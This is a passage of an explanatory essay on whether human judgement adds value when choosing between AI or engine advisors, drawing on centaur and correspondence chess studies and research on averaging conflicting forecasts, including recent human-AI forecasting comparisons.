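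Other parts of a centaur's success had little to do with choosing between engines. Alvin Alcala finished a point behind the winning team, led by Anson Williams, in the 2014 Freestyle Battle, according to the Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how he built a huge database of games and tested his opening choices in matches between engines. He also prepared for one opponent that was an engine playing by itself, because such an engine is predictable. Someone who measured only tournament results would count this preparation as skill with engines.

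Nickel thought chess masters had done poorly in early freestyle events because they knew too little about computers. By 2014 they had learned more, and he expected they could win prizes with some training. If he was right, chess strength and skill with engines are both useful, and the early results understated the value of chess strength because few people had both.

### What ratings predicted for 112 players

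Accounts of single tournaments cannot separate the effect of chess strength from that of other differences between teams. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same people's results with and without engines. They collected data from all official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017, identified 112 participants who belonged to the international chess federation, and added these players' ordinary tournament games from 2000 onwards.

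The main analysis covered 4,929 conventional games (played without engines), 905 centaur games and 122 engine games. In engine games, a person selected the engine and adjusted its settings beforehand, and the engine then chose every move. For each format, the researchers estimated how a player's Elo rating changed the chances of a win, a draw or a loss, allowing for the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces and several other factors.

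In conventional chess, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win and about 16 percentage points less likely to lose. In centaur games, the effect on winning disappeared. The table shows the effect of 200 extra rating points on a player's odds, converted from the published estimates. A figure of 1 means no effect.

| | Odds of a win rather than a draw | Odds of a loss rather than a draw |
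|---|---|---|
| Conventional games | × 2.6 | × 0.45 |
| Centaur games | × 1.02 | × 0.84 |
| Centaur games, allowing for engine strength | × 0.94 | × 0.73 |

The moves played suggest why. Krakowski and colleagues used Stockfish 10 to count unusually good and bad moves. Centaurs made unusually bad moves at 16 percent of the rate in conventional games, and unusually good moves at 42 percent of the conventional rate. This fits Kasparov's view that computers had cancelled out his tactical advantage over Topalov. Centaur games also ended in draws more often, 54 percent of the time compared with 39 percent in conventional games, which left fewer wins for ratings to predict.

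The researchers then tested whether some people were reliably better with engines by scoring each player's past results in centaur tournaments, much like an Elo rating. The score predicted results in later centaur games. Players whose score was one standard deviation higher were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. The number of centaur games a player had played made no difference, so the score measured more than experience.

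Finally, they tested whether this score correlated with ordinary chess strength. They found no clear relation in centaur chess and a negative but statistically fairly weak one in engine tournaments. They concluded that engines make traditional chess ability obsolete and that success comes to depend on a new ability to work with machines.

The winners' backgrounds seemed to suggest that choosing well between engines takes more than chess strength. The researchers found information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners, and 10 of these had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only 6 had an official chess rating, averaging 1,994. This evidence would be more convincing with the same figures for the losers, since many entrants in computer-chess tournaments may have technical degrees and modest ratings.

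### How far the results support a separate skill

The finding about wins in centaur games is fairly solid. Judging by the reported p-values, 200 extra rating points are unlikely to multiply the odds of a centaur win by more than about 1.3, compared with 2.6 in conventional chess. A high rating therefore helps much less with an engine than without one.

Higher-rated centaurs still lost less often, so "obsolete" is too strong. Krakowski and colleagues call this effect negligible, but 200 extra rating points cut the odds of a loss rather than a draw by about 16 percent, and by about 27 percent in the 499 games where they could also allow for engine strength. Centaurs also won slightly less often against higher-rated opponents. The researchers' further tests favoured no meaningful effect, but such tests can easily miss a small one. Avoiding one loss in six would matter a good deal in medical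 decisions.

The engine games provide almost no evidence for or against an effect of Elo on winning. There are only 122 of them, and the standard error of the estimated effect is about eight times the size of the effect in conventional chess. Ratings could have mattered as much as they do in conventional chess without the analysis detecting it. These games are also less relevant to arbitration, because the person made no choices between moves once play began.

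Another weakness is that the researchers inferred skill with engines from earlier results. A player who has a fast computer, well-prepared openings or a good teammate this year will probably have them next year too, so past success would predict future success even if everyone chose between engines equally well. The researchers partly addressed this by also measuring how many engines a player had used before. Players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. That is some evidence that familiarity with different advisors helps, but keen players may both try more engines and prepare more thoroughly.

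The test of whether chess strength and engine skill are related is weaker than it sounds, because it compared each player only with himself or herself at other times, and adults' ratings usually change slowly. If a player improved from 1,800 to 1,830, for example, the test measured whether that player's results with engines also improved. It did not compare an 1,800 player with a 2,400 player, which is the comparison that matters when choosing an arbiter. This problem does not affect the finding about wins, because the analysis of game results compared different players.

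Centaur tournaments also drew weaker players over time. Their average rating was 2,462 in 2005, close to the 2,487 in the conventional games, but had fallen to 1,928 by 2014. Krakowski and colleagues think strong players left because their strength no longer helped. They repeated the analysis for 2005–2008, when more strong players took part, and the results held.

Even so, the people who choose to enter may not be representative of everyone else. Suppose 400 people are split equally into four groups by chess strength (strong or weak) and computer skill (high or low), so that the two abilities are unrelated. If everyone enters except the 100 people who have neither ability, all 100 weak players who enter are good with computers, but only half of the 200 strong players are. Among entrants, the stronger players would then have less computer skill on average, which could hide some of the benefit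 of chess strength. The amateurs of 2005 may have been selected in the same way, since they probably would not have entered unless they were unusually good with engines.

The data don't record what the engines proposed, which is the most important limit on what they can show about choosing between engines. A centaur might have used one engine and accepted all its moves, or compared five and overruled them twice. Results also depend on opening preparation, hardware and time management. It is possible that strong players chose better whenever engines disagreed, but that the disagreements were too rare, or mattered too little, to change many results.

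Researchers have mostly studied other questions since then. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 groups of chess studies published from 2023 to 2026 and found that collaboration between humans and AI remained one of the less explored topics.

### A simulation of the disagreements

One study does isolate the moments of disagreement, but it uses programs instead of people. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) built a team much like Dreihirn from two chess programs. Maia had learned from human games and played like a strong amateur rated about 1900. Leela had learned only by playing against itself. The team played any move that both programs proposed, and a third program, the manager, chose between their moves when they differed.

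This let the researchers vary the manager's chess strength while keeping the advisors the same. Their expert manager was Stockfish, which rated both proposed moves and picked the better one. They then made it a stronger player by letting it search more deeply. They also trained another kind of manager, which was given the position but not the two proposed moves. It learned from the results of many games which advisor to choose in which sort of position. Each team played 1,000 games against a weaker setting of Stockfish. When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, the scores were as follows.

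| Who chose the moves | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2 |
| Maia alone | 40.0 |
| Team with Stockfish choosing, shallowest search | 47.8 |
| Team with Stockfish choosing, best result with a deeper search | 50.1 |
| Team with the manager trained on results | 54.4 |
| Team with a nearly perfect chooser | 79.9 |

Expertise clearly helped, since even the weakest Stockfish manager improved on Maia by almost 8 points. But more expertise added little. Stockfish at its deepest setting would have scored 94.2 percent playing its own moves, yet no expert-managed team scored above 50.1 percent. The manager trained on results did better, though its training did not include the rules of chess.

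The researchers think a strong expert fails partly because it chooses moves that its team may not follow up well. It might choose an attacking move that wins if the next ten moves are accurate, but Maia and Leela choose those moves and may not find the right ones. A manager that has learned how the two play can choose positions they handle well. A strong chess player advised by weaker programs could make the same mistake as the expert.

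This supports the view that knowing the advisors differs from knowing the subject, but the trained manager still relied on some chess knowledge. Shoresh and Loewenstein found that it paid more attention to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to safe ones, so it had learned something about how pieces move. They found no sign that it was predicting the two players' moves and judging them as an expert would. They suggest that a human centaur who knew no chess would probably fail.

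It was also hard to turn what the manager had learned into a simple rule. The researchers described positions by features such as the number of legal moves and the safety of the pieces, and trained a formula to choose a player from a weighted sum of these features, but it picked the same player every time. An organisation might have similar trouble writing down when to trust each advisor, even after someone had learned to judge this.

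When the players were unequal, the trained manager no longer did better than the expert. With a somewhat stronger Leela, it still improved on Leela alone, but less than the expert did. With larger gaps, neither manager improved on Leela, although the nearly perfect chooser still improved on it by a wide margin. The weaker player had the better move in only a few important positions, and both managers struggled to identify those positions. Anyone choosing between a very good AI advisor and a mediocre one faces the same difficulty.

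It is uncertain how far these results apply to people. Maia only imitates human moves, and the trained manager had far more practice with one pair of players and one opponent than a person is likely to get. Chess is also a long series of decisions. Shoresh and Loewenstein note that for a one-off decision, an expert who rates both options would be the best possible manager. Someone who asks two AI systems a factual question is closer to that case, so the limits of expertise in their simulation may not apply.

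## What human judgement adds when engines are nearly perfect

In correspondence chess, players have days to choose between engines, so haste cannot explain a bad choice. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF, 2026) normally gives each player 50 days for every 10 moves in games on its server. Players may consult engines, books, databases and tablebases, which give the exact result of any position with up to seven pieces. In individual events, they must "decide their own moves" and may not discuss a game in progress with anyone else. They can play as centaurs, combining their own judgement with eng**analysis**, and have far more time than the centaurs who narrowly outscored engines in timed games in 2014.

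*USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) describes how the winner of the federation's 32nd world championship used that time. Edwards ran two powerful servers and sometimes let the engines analyse a single move for five days or more. When they rated several moves almost equally, he studied grandmaster games with a similar pawn structure, formed a plan and used the engines to test it, rather than simply taking the top-rated move.

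### Moves the engines missed

*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives an example from before neural-network engines became standard. Edwards was White against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, and after 20 moves the engines recommended castling. This would have left him a pawn ahead in an ending where each side had a queen and a bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours. White's bishop could never attack a dark square, so Black could set up a blockade on the dark squares and draw. A 2014 book on the opening also recommended only castling.

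Edwards played 21.Rb5 instead, which led to an ending with rooks in place of the queens. The bishops were still on opposite colours, but he judged that White could win this version. The ending arose at move 32 and he won at move 77. The win was too far ahead for the engines to find at move 21.

A player who knew that engines overrate an extra pawn in such endings would have had reason to distrust the evaluation, but that knowledge would not have suggested a better move. To find one, Edwards had to know enough chess to tell which of these endings can be won. Knowledge of the engines probably helped him decide where to look. Choosing between engines would not have been enough, because they shared the error.

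His 2017 win against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, depended more on how he used the engine. At move 12 Edwards played a bishop move that engines rejected even after days of analysis, because it seemed to lose a knight. White can answer the threat to the knight with a winning bishop sacrifice on h7. The engine confirmed this when the sacrifice was entered by hand and the analysis started from there. Entering moves by hand had also revealed the winning check that Günes missed in the 2014 freestyle event.

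Anyone can enter moves by hand, but someone has to suspect which line is worth entering. Edwards had written a book about this type of bishop sacrifice. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position about a month after the game ended and played a different move. Edwards told Carter (2022), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that he had been "no prodigy" at ordinary chess. Deep knowledge of one pattern mattered more than general strength, as opening preparation did for the amateurs who won in 2005.

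Edwards, a champion, picked these examples from his own wins. They show that a person could correct the engines, but not how often he overruled them and was wrong. Measuring his selection accuracy would require a record of what the engines proposed at every move, including the moves where he should have followed their advice.

### Nickel against Hydra

Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster, beat the chess supercomputer Hydra in two games of a match that began in September 2004. His over-the-board rating was modest, at about 2100 according to a comment on the Chessgames page *Arno Nickel* (2005). In June 2005 Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, lost a match to Hydra by 5.5 to 0.5 (ChessBase, 2005).

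The contrast between Nickel and Adams mostly shows how much engines and time can add to a moderately strong player, not that Nickel's judgement was better. Nickel could consult engines, while Adams played alone. Nickel says in *Nickel – Hydra* that each side had 20 days for the game plus two days per move, compared with a few hours in a tournament game. Adams also faced a newer and faster version of Hydra. A rating of 2100 from unaided games against the clock is a poor measure of what Nickel could work out in two days.

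In *Adams can beat Hydra!*, Lutzenberger quotes Nickel as saying that once Hydra had misjudged a quiet position, deeper calculation would not correct the mistake. Hydra had far more time in its games against him than in a tournament, yet he thought it played most of the critical positions no better. Nickel therefore looked for positions that called for long-term planning. In *Hydra*, his notes on the game he played as Black, he explains that he chose the French Defence partly for its strategic character.

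In the game with White, Nickel prepared to push a pawn towards Hydra's king. At move 23 Hydra advanced a pawn on the other side of the board, but Nickel thought it should have challenged his advanced pawns instead. After the queens were exchanged, his knight settled on a central square where Hydra could not dislodge it, and Hydra resigned at move 43. Nickel knew what kind of position to aim for because he knew Hydra's weakness, but he and his engines still had to play it well. His notes do not show how much of the credit belongs to him and how much to the engines.

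Nickel understood Hydra but forecast the Adams match badly. He expected a 3–3 draw and thought Adams might win. He knew where the machine was weak but overestimated how far a person without an engine could exploit that weakness.

### How the wins disappeared

Decisive games were once common in correspondence championships. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship in 1968 with 14 points out of 16, three points ahead of the runners-up (Silver, 2022, *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*).

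In the 32nd final, which ended in October 2022, 17 players played 136 games, and only 17 of those games had a winner. One player lost 13 of the 17, and he appears to have forfeited nearly all his games, according to The Spectator Australia. Of the 120 games that did not involve him, 116 were draws, and The Spectator Australia counts only one of the other four as an ordinary win.

Edwards won the championship on a tie-break because an opponent entered the wrong move by mistake. That gave him one of his two wins. The other was against the player who seems to have forfeited, and he drew his remaining 14 games. Three other players also finished with 9 points and two wins, so the title went to a further tie-break, which adds the final scores of the opponents a player beat to half the scores of those the player drew with. Edwards had 68.25 and the others had 68. All four had beaten the player with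 the apparent forfeits, so the difference came from their other win. The opponent who entered the wrong move finished with 8 points, while the players whom the other three beat finished with 7.5.

Edwards had worked much harder on a 119-move draw with Sergey Osipov. He spent thousands of hours on the game, following a plan to force one of Black's pawns down the board. For long stretches, the engines gave more than a dozen moves the same evaluation, so he could not use them to rank those moves. He is convinced that he missed a win somewhere, but he has not found it. If there was no win, even the best choice among those moves would have led to a draw.

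The 34th final began in December 2024. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) stated on 23 August that 54 percent of the final's games had finished, all as draws. If this final also has 17 players, that is about 73 games. Quick draws may finish before harder games, so a few wins could still come. The results so far are also only weak evidence that wins have become rarer since 2022, because they were already rare. If each game still had the 4 in 120 chance of a winner seen in the 32nd final, 73 games would all end in draws about 8 percent of the time.

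### Why the choice stopped affecting the result

Chess has a drawing margin, meaning a player can stand slightly worse and still draw with good defence. If two engines propose different moves and both hold the draw, the player's choice between them doesn't affect the result, so there is no selection accuracy to measure. If the opponent's moves are just as safe, neither chess knowledge nor arbitration skill can produce a win.

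Suppose an engine's preferred move turns a draw into a loss once in every 1,000 moves. A player who follows the engine for 50 moves will make at least one such mistake in about 4.9 percent of games. A good arbiter could prevent some of these losses and, over many games, would score better than a bad one. If the engine makes this mistake once in 100,000 moves, the figure falls to 0.05 percent, or one game in 2,000, and even a perfect arbiter would almost never change a result. If both players followed the engine in every game of a 136-game final, there would be about an 87 percent chance that none of them made a losing mistake.

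A human can still do worse than the engines by playing a losing move that none of them proposed. This happened in the game Edwards won through his opponent's input error. Checking the move before sending it would have helped the opponent more than a better understanding of chess.

Edwards instead attributes the draws to the skill and time that correspondence grandmasters put into their games, and he challenges doubters to prove that a laptop running Stockfish would be enough. He also blames a poor Russian team result on sanctions that kept the players from getting powerful computers, which suggests that the quality of the advisors still mattered then. The crosstable of a final cannot show whether the players' skill is needed, because every finalist has both strong engines and long experience. A better test would be to enter a player who always accepted one good engine's first choice. If that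 player also drew every game, the finalists' judgement would not be necessary for holding a draw, though it might still matter in positions that were harder to defend.

### Attempts to separate the players

In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) writes that around 98 percent of games in many tournaments are draws. He organised a test, with 13 players and 78 games, of a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. Play began on 15 November 2025. A win earns 5 points. In a draw, a player who finishes with more material gets 3 points and the opponent gets 1, while an equal draw gives each player 2. These points are used only to break ties. Nickel announced the test before play began and expected the first results to take months.

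Rutar's system changes the goal, which makes some disagreements matter again. A player who gives up a pawn to reach a safe draw loses nothing under normal scoring but can lose a point under Rutar's. A reader of Nickel's article objected that the side with less material sometimes has the winning chances, and that players would stop making sacrifices. Rutar expects White to play more ambitiously, because an equal draw would count as a success for Black.

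ICCF's rules allow another tie-break that rewards players for predicting their opponents' moves. Over an agreed part of the game, each player enters a conditional reply in advance and earns a point each time the opponent plays the predicted move. If the game is a draw, the player with more of these points gets the tie-break point, and Black gets it if they are level. BdF's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (2025), the German federation's news list, records the tie-break's use in the Janko Bohak Memorial, an open tournament announced that October. The tie-break may reward knowing which move the opponent's engine will recommend, which is useful knowledge about an advisor but not the same as knowing when the engine is wrong.

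ICCF also runs thematic tournaments, in which players must start with prescribed moves. An opening that puts one side close to losing would leave less room for harmless mistakes, though ICCF's rules do not describe these tournaments as a way to reduce draws. The federation has also added a world title in Chess960, a form of shuffle chess.

Shuffling the starting position does not guarantee a clear winner. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports on a final in which seven players met each other twice. The event finished in June 2026, nearly four years after it began. Number of wins, opponents' scores and head-to-head results did not break the tie for first place, and an extra tie-break rule favoured the lower-rated player.

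Part of the reason for such changes is practical. ICCF normally requires a score above 50 percent for promotion to a higher stage, so nobody advances from a section in which every game is a draw. ICCF waives this requirement in events that use the prediction tie-break.

### Why other fields may differ

Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade, and calls correspondence chess a "canary in the coal mine". His comparison is most convincing for tasks with a wide margin for error. If two advisors suggest different routes to the airport and both get the traveller there an hour early, the choice hardly matters. Many other tasks have no such margin. When forecasts are scored by squared error, for example, a forecast of 70 percent always gets a different score from one of 80 percent, even if both are good.

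Chess players also agree on the goal. When people disagree about aims, such as whether an operation is worth the risk, even perfect predictions would not settle the dispute. In chess too, a move's value depends on the goal. Rutar's scoring counts material, so two moves that are equally good for drawing may score differently.

Engines can also play a game to its end and learn from the result, and tablebases give exact answers for positions with few pieces. Business plans and diagnoses seldom get such clear feedback, so advisors in those fields, and the people choosing between them, can have blind spots that last longer.

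Correspondence chess players also face opponents with equally good advisors, which cancels much of what either side gains from its own. A doctor choosing between two diagnoses has no such opponent, so even if the advisors are usually excellent, a patient can benefit each time the doctor notices that one of them is wrong.

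## Do people beat a simple average when forecasts conflict?

Unlike chess moves, conflicting forecasts can be averaged, so a person's judgement only adds something if it beats that average.

### How often a chooser has to be right

Soll and Larrick (2009) compared choosing one source with averaging the sources in a model that depends on the chance of identifying the better source, how much the sources differ in accuracy, and how much their errors overlap. They were surprised to find that averaging was more effective.

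A small calculation helps explain why. Suppose two equally accurate advisors make independent errors that follow a bell curve, and call the average size of one advisor's error 1. The closer of their two estimates will then be off by 0.59 on average and the other by 1.41. An arbiter who picks the closer one with probability q has

average error = 1.41 − 0.83q.

Choosing between the two estimates by coin toss gives an error of 1, and an arbiter who picks the closer one 75 percent of the time (q = 0.75) reduces it to 0.79. The plain average of the two has an error of 0.71, so an arbiter must pick the closer estimate about 85 percent of the time to match it. An arbiter with q = 0.75 therefore does worse than averaging here, although on yes/no questions the same arbiter was a clear improvement on two equally good advisors.

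The average is easier to beat when advisors share errors. Language models answering Fermi questions have an error correlation of 0.59. At that level, averaging removes only 11 percent of the error, and an arbiter must choose correctly about 66 percent of the time to match the average. Averaging also helps less when one advisor is much more accurate than the other. If their errors are independent, the average is more accurate than the better advisor unless the weaker one's typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large.

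### Why people choose anyway

Many people don't realise that averaging helps. In Larrick and Soll's 2006 paper *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, participants often believed that the average of two people's estimates would be no more accurate than a typical estimate. They made this mistake when they were given summaries of past accuracy, when they saw individual examples and when they reasoned in general terms. The mistake was less common when they saw the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth more often.

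Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, put a similar question to 96 adults. In the question, five committee members forecast attendance at films, with average errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Asked how far off the average of all five forecasts would be, 67 participants answered 30. That is right only if all five members always err in the same direction. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average will typically be off by about 15, a smaller error than four of the five members make on average.

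Following the best member would be even better in this example, because everybody knows who it is. Real track records are a less dependable guide to who is best. Mannes and colleagues describe Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of about 50 economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* in the second half of 2005. Over the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

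People who already have an opinion also give it too much weight. When they see one other person's estimate, they move about 30 percent of the way towards it on average, while weighting the two equally would take them 50 percent of the way. But people often choose one estimate instead of combining the two. According to Mannes and colleagues, participants in Soll and Larrick's 2009 work kept their own estimate 36 percent of the time, adopted the advisor's 10 percent of the time, and moved close to the middle only 17.5 percent of the time.

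An arbiter with no estimate of their own may do better. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's, even though they got identical feedback about past accuracy in both cases. Neither usual explanation, that people know the reasons behind their own opinion or that they think too highly of themselves, adequately accounted for the difference.

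Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, argue that decision makers could improve by suspending their own judgement. In their experiment on the calories in food, some participants had to combine other people's estimates without first being able to form their own. This advice conflicts with the view that an arbiter needs domain expertise, and it probably best suits arbiters whose own estimates would be poor. An expert whose errors differ from the advisors' could instead write down an estimate before seeing theirs, then average it with them.

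A person's opinion can also influence the advice they get. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, reports that three-quarters of people who wanted to look competent mentioned their own answer when asking for advice. Soll suggests that people say they have an answer in mind without revealing it. Users of an AI advisor have nobody to impress, so they can leave their opinion out.

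In *The Benefit of Additional Opinions*, Yaniv (2006) notes that people also tend to discount dissenters. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue that people undervalue independent opinions when these conflict, and trust agreement even when it arises because the opinions were not independent. Someone consulting several AI models could therefore dismiss the one that makes different errors, and feel reassured when the others agree because they make the same ones.

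### Choosing between economists

Mannes and colleagues also compared three policies on real data: following whoever had the best record so far, averaging everyone, and averaging a small group with the best records. The data were about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies, of quantities such as temperatures and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists from 1969 to 2009. The table gives each policy's error as a percentage of the average panel member's. The figures for small groups are averages over groups of two to ten.

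| Policy | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best in the last round | 88 | 85 |
| Follow the best over the whole record | 75 | 90 |
| Average everyone | 63 | 79 |
| Average a small group, chosen on the last round | 66 | 74 |
| Average a small group, chosen on the whole record | 58 | 76 |

Averaging everyone's estimates was more accurate than following the best performer in both datasets. Small groups did about as well as the whole panel, and sometimes slightly better, because they leave out the worst judges without depending on a single person. Averaging helped less with the economists, probably because they work from much the same data and so make similar errors.

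The researchers then tested whether people could find a good policy themselves. They gave 80 students the records of 11 economists who had forecast the interest rate on American Treasury bills in 24 half-yearly surveys. In each period, half the students could pick one economist or the average of all 11, while the other half could also average any subset. Accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

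Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always averaging all 11 forecasts. Averaging, which required no thought, had a typical error of 0.48 percentage points, slightly below the 0.50 for students who could pick subsets and the 0.52 for those who could not.

The students seem to have drawn too strong a conclusion from the economists' track records, though these were the right evidence to use, as Goldman would have advised. In the first period, before there were any records, 66 of the 80 students chose the average. In later periods the median was 17. Students who could not pick subsets followed a single economist 80 percent of the time, and those who could pick them most often chose two economists, which was too few. Always taking the two best from the previous period would have given an error of 0.51, while taking the best three would have given 0.47 and beaten the full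 average in 16 of 23 periods.

The students did not see the economists' new forecasts before choosing, so the experiment measures how well people use track records. It does not test whether they can tell a sensible forecast from a silly one.

### Choosing between statistical models

For *Judgmental Selection of Forecasting Models* (2018), Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues recruited 693 participants, mostly students but including 90 forecasting practitioners. They showed them graphs of 32 real monthly series, such as a company might use to plan production, along with forecasts for the next year from four statistical models. The models differed in whether they assumed a trend and whether they assumed a seasonal pattern.

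About half the participants picked a model directly. The others ticked boxes for whether they saw a trend and a seasonal pattern, and the software used the matching model. For comparison, the researchers also used an automatic criterion that selects the model with the best fit to past data, after a penalty for complexity. They had chosen the series so that this criterion selected the best forecast for half of them, compared with 36 percent of the 1,428 monthly series in the full collection.

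The table gives two measures of error, and lower is better on both. The scaled error compares each model's mistakes with the usual month-to-month change in the series.

| Method | Percentage error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.5 | 1.104 |
| Automatic criterion | 24.6 | 0.971 |
| One person picking a model | 23.5 | 1.031 |
| One person ticking boxes | 23.3 | 0.982 |
| Plain average of all four models | 22.0 | 0.985 |
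| Average of the criterion's two best models | 23.1 | 0.921 |
| Average of the criterion's choice and one person's | 22.9 | 0.930 |
| Blend weighted by five people's choices | 21.7 | 0.903 |

People who picked a model directly did worse than the simple average on both measures. Those who ticked boxes did worse on percentage error and about the same on scaled error. People had lower percentage errors than the automatic criterion but did no better on scaled error. They also picked the worst of the four models less often than the criterion did.

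Averaging one person's choice with the criterion's choice improved on both. However, averaging the criterion's two best models worked about equally well, so in this test a person added about as much accuracy as a second model. Five people did better when their choices were used as votes to weight an average of the models. Using only the model with the most votes was less accurate, though it still beat the criterion on average.

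### Who is good at it?

Petropoulos and colleagues provide one of the few direct measurements of how much people differ in this ability. Participants scored from 32 to 83 on a scale where 100 means always choosing the best model, but luck over 32 choices could account for much of that range. When the researchers separated the sources of variation, lasting differences between people explained about 0.3 percent of the variation in scaled error, while differences between the series explained 82 percent.

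Professional experience made little difference either, except that practitioners who ticked boxes had significantly lower scaled errors than students who did. The design of the task mattered more. Ticking boxes instead of picking a model reduced the scaled error by 0.050, while being one standard deviation better than the average participant reduced it by only 0.031. An organisation with a similar task would gain more from changing the question it asks people than from searching for gifted people.

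This counts against a strong version of the separate-skill view, at least for short tasks of this kind. It is weaker evidence about domain expertise, because participants saw only graphs and did not know what the numbers measured. For example, a manager who knew that a large customer was about to leave could reject all four forecasts.

Studies of experts usually measure how well they forecast, not how well they merge forecasts, which is a different ability. *SSC Journal Club*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, discusses a study in which people predicted the results of different versions of an experiment in economics and psychology. Professors had an average error of 169 on the experiment's scale and doctoral students 171, compared with 187 for undergraduates and 271 for online workers. The professors' field made no difference. Experts and laypeople did about equally well at ranking the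 versions from least to most effective. An arbiter who only needs to know which option will work best might therefore gain little from such expertise, though nobody in the study had to judge between other people's forecasts.

### How AI now compares with top forecasters

The value of human judgement also depends on how good the AI forecasts are. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cites a public tournament in which expert forecasters beat AI systems by a significant margin, but that gap has since almost disappeared.

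Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest difference is far too small to tell from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

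The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that the institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

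If people and AI are now equally accurate, the case for averaging their forecasts is strong, because the average should beat both unless they always agree. An arbiter who instead chooses one forecast each time would have to beat that average, which can require picking the more accurate forecast very often.

Averaging more advisors is not always better, though. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots, they finished 12 points behind the professionals, compared with 0.26 points for the ten best bots. Including the weak bots hurt accuracy more than the larger number of forecasts helped. Mannes and colleagues found a less extreme version of this effect with economists. To benefit from using only the ten best bots, an organisation has to pick them in advance, using their records on earlier questions.

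### People forecasting with AI

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers told it to be overconfident. The study did not isolate the cause of the improvement. People's own unaided forecasts are also the easiest baseline to beat.

The pilot study *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) also compared people with the AI. Teams of three, some with access to one of four language models, discussed questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events. Each member then entered a forecast. The questions resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, so the models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro) are well behind current ones.

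The score is the average squared error of the probabilities, multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 25. Ming afterwards sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
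| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| The market's prices | – | 3.5 |

As a group, the 42 people with AI scored about 13.5, slightly better than people without it and far worse than the models alone. The nine who used the model to confirm a guess would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. Only the nine who reasoned back and forth with it did better than the AI, and they scored slightly worse than the market.

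Those nine are the study's best evidence that human judgement can add to an AI forecast, but the evidence is weak. Ming defined the groups after seeing how people worked, and members of the same team are not independent cases. The study also did not fix when people made their forecasts relative to the market, so anyone who copied the current price would have scored close to 3.5 without any skill. Oddly, people who mostly adopted the model's answer did much worse than the models, which suggests that something else went wrong when they used it.

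Ming did not test a plain average of each person's own forecast and the AI's, but the published scores allow a rough estimate. If a typical person's errors were unrelated to the model's, the average would score about 5, slightly better than the model alone. The gain is so small because these people's typical errors were about 1.6 times as large as the model's. If the errors had a correlation above about 0.1, the average would be worse than the model. The successful nine scored better than this estimate, but they may also have been better forecasters to begin with, in which case averaging would have worked better for them too.

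In the same study, people without AI who scored higher on reasoning tests made better forecasts, with a correlation of about 0.45. Among people with AI, that correlation was only 0.10, and the best predictor was perspective-taking, the tendency to consider other people's points of view, at 0.32. Ming concludes that working well with AI draws on different abilities from reasoning well without it. That would support the separate-skill view, but in groups this small, a difference as large as the one between 0.45 and 0.10 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

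Giving the human forecast to the AI doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), DeepSeek's R1 models received a human crowd's combined forecast, but their own forecasts did not measurably improve. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) instead proposes having the model predict whether people will guess too high or too low, then adjust its own forecast in the opposite direction. If the model predicts this correctly, its errors will tend to cancel people's errors in a simple average. An AI advisor built this way could be less accurate alone but more useful when its forecast is combined with people's.

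*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd's combined judgement worse. This can happen when people who consult the same model start making the same errors. Collecting people's forecasts before they see the AI's would keep those shared errors out of the average.

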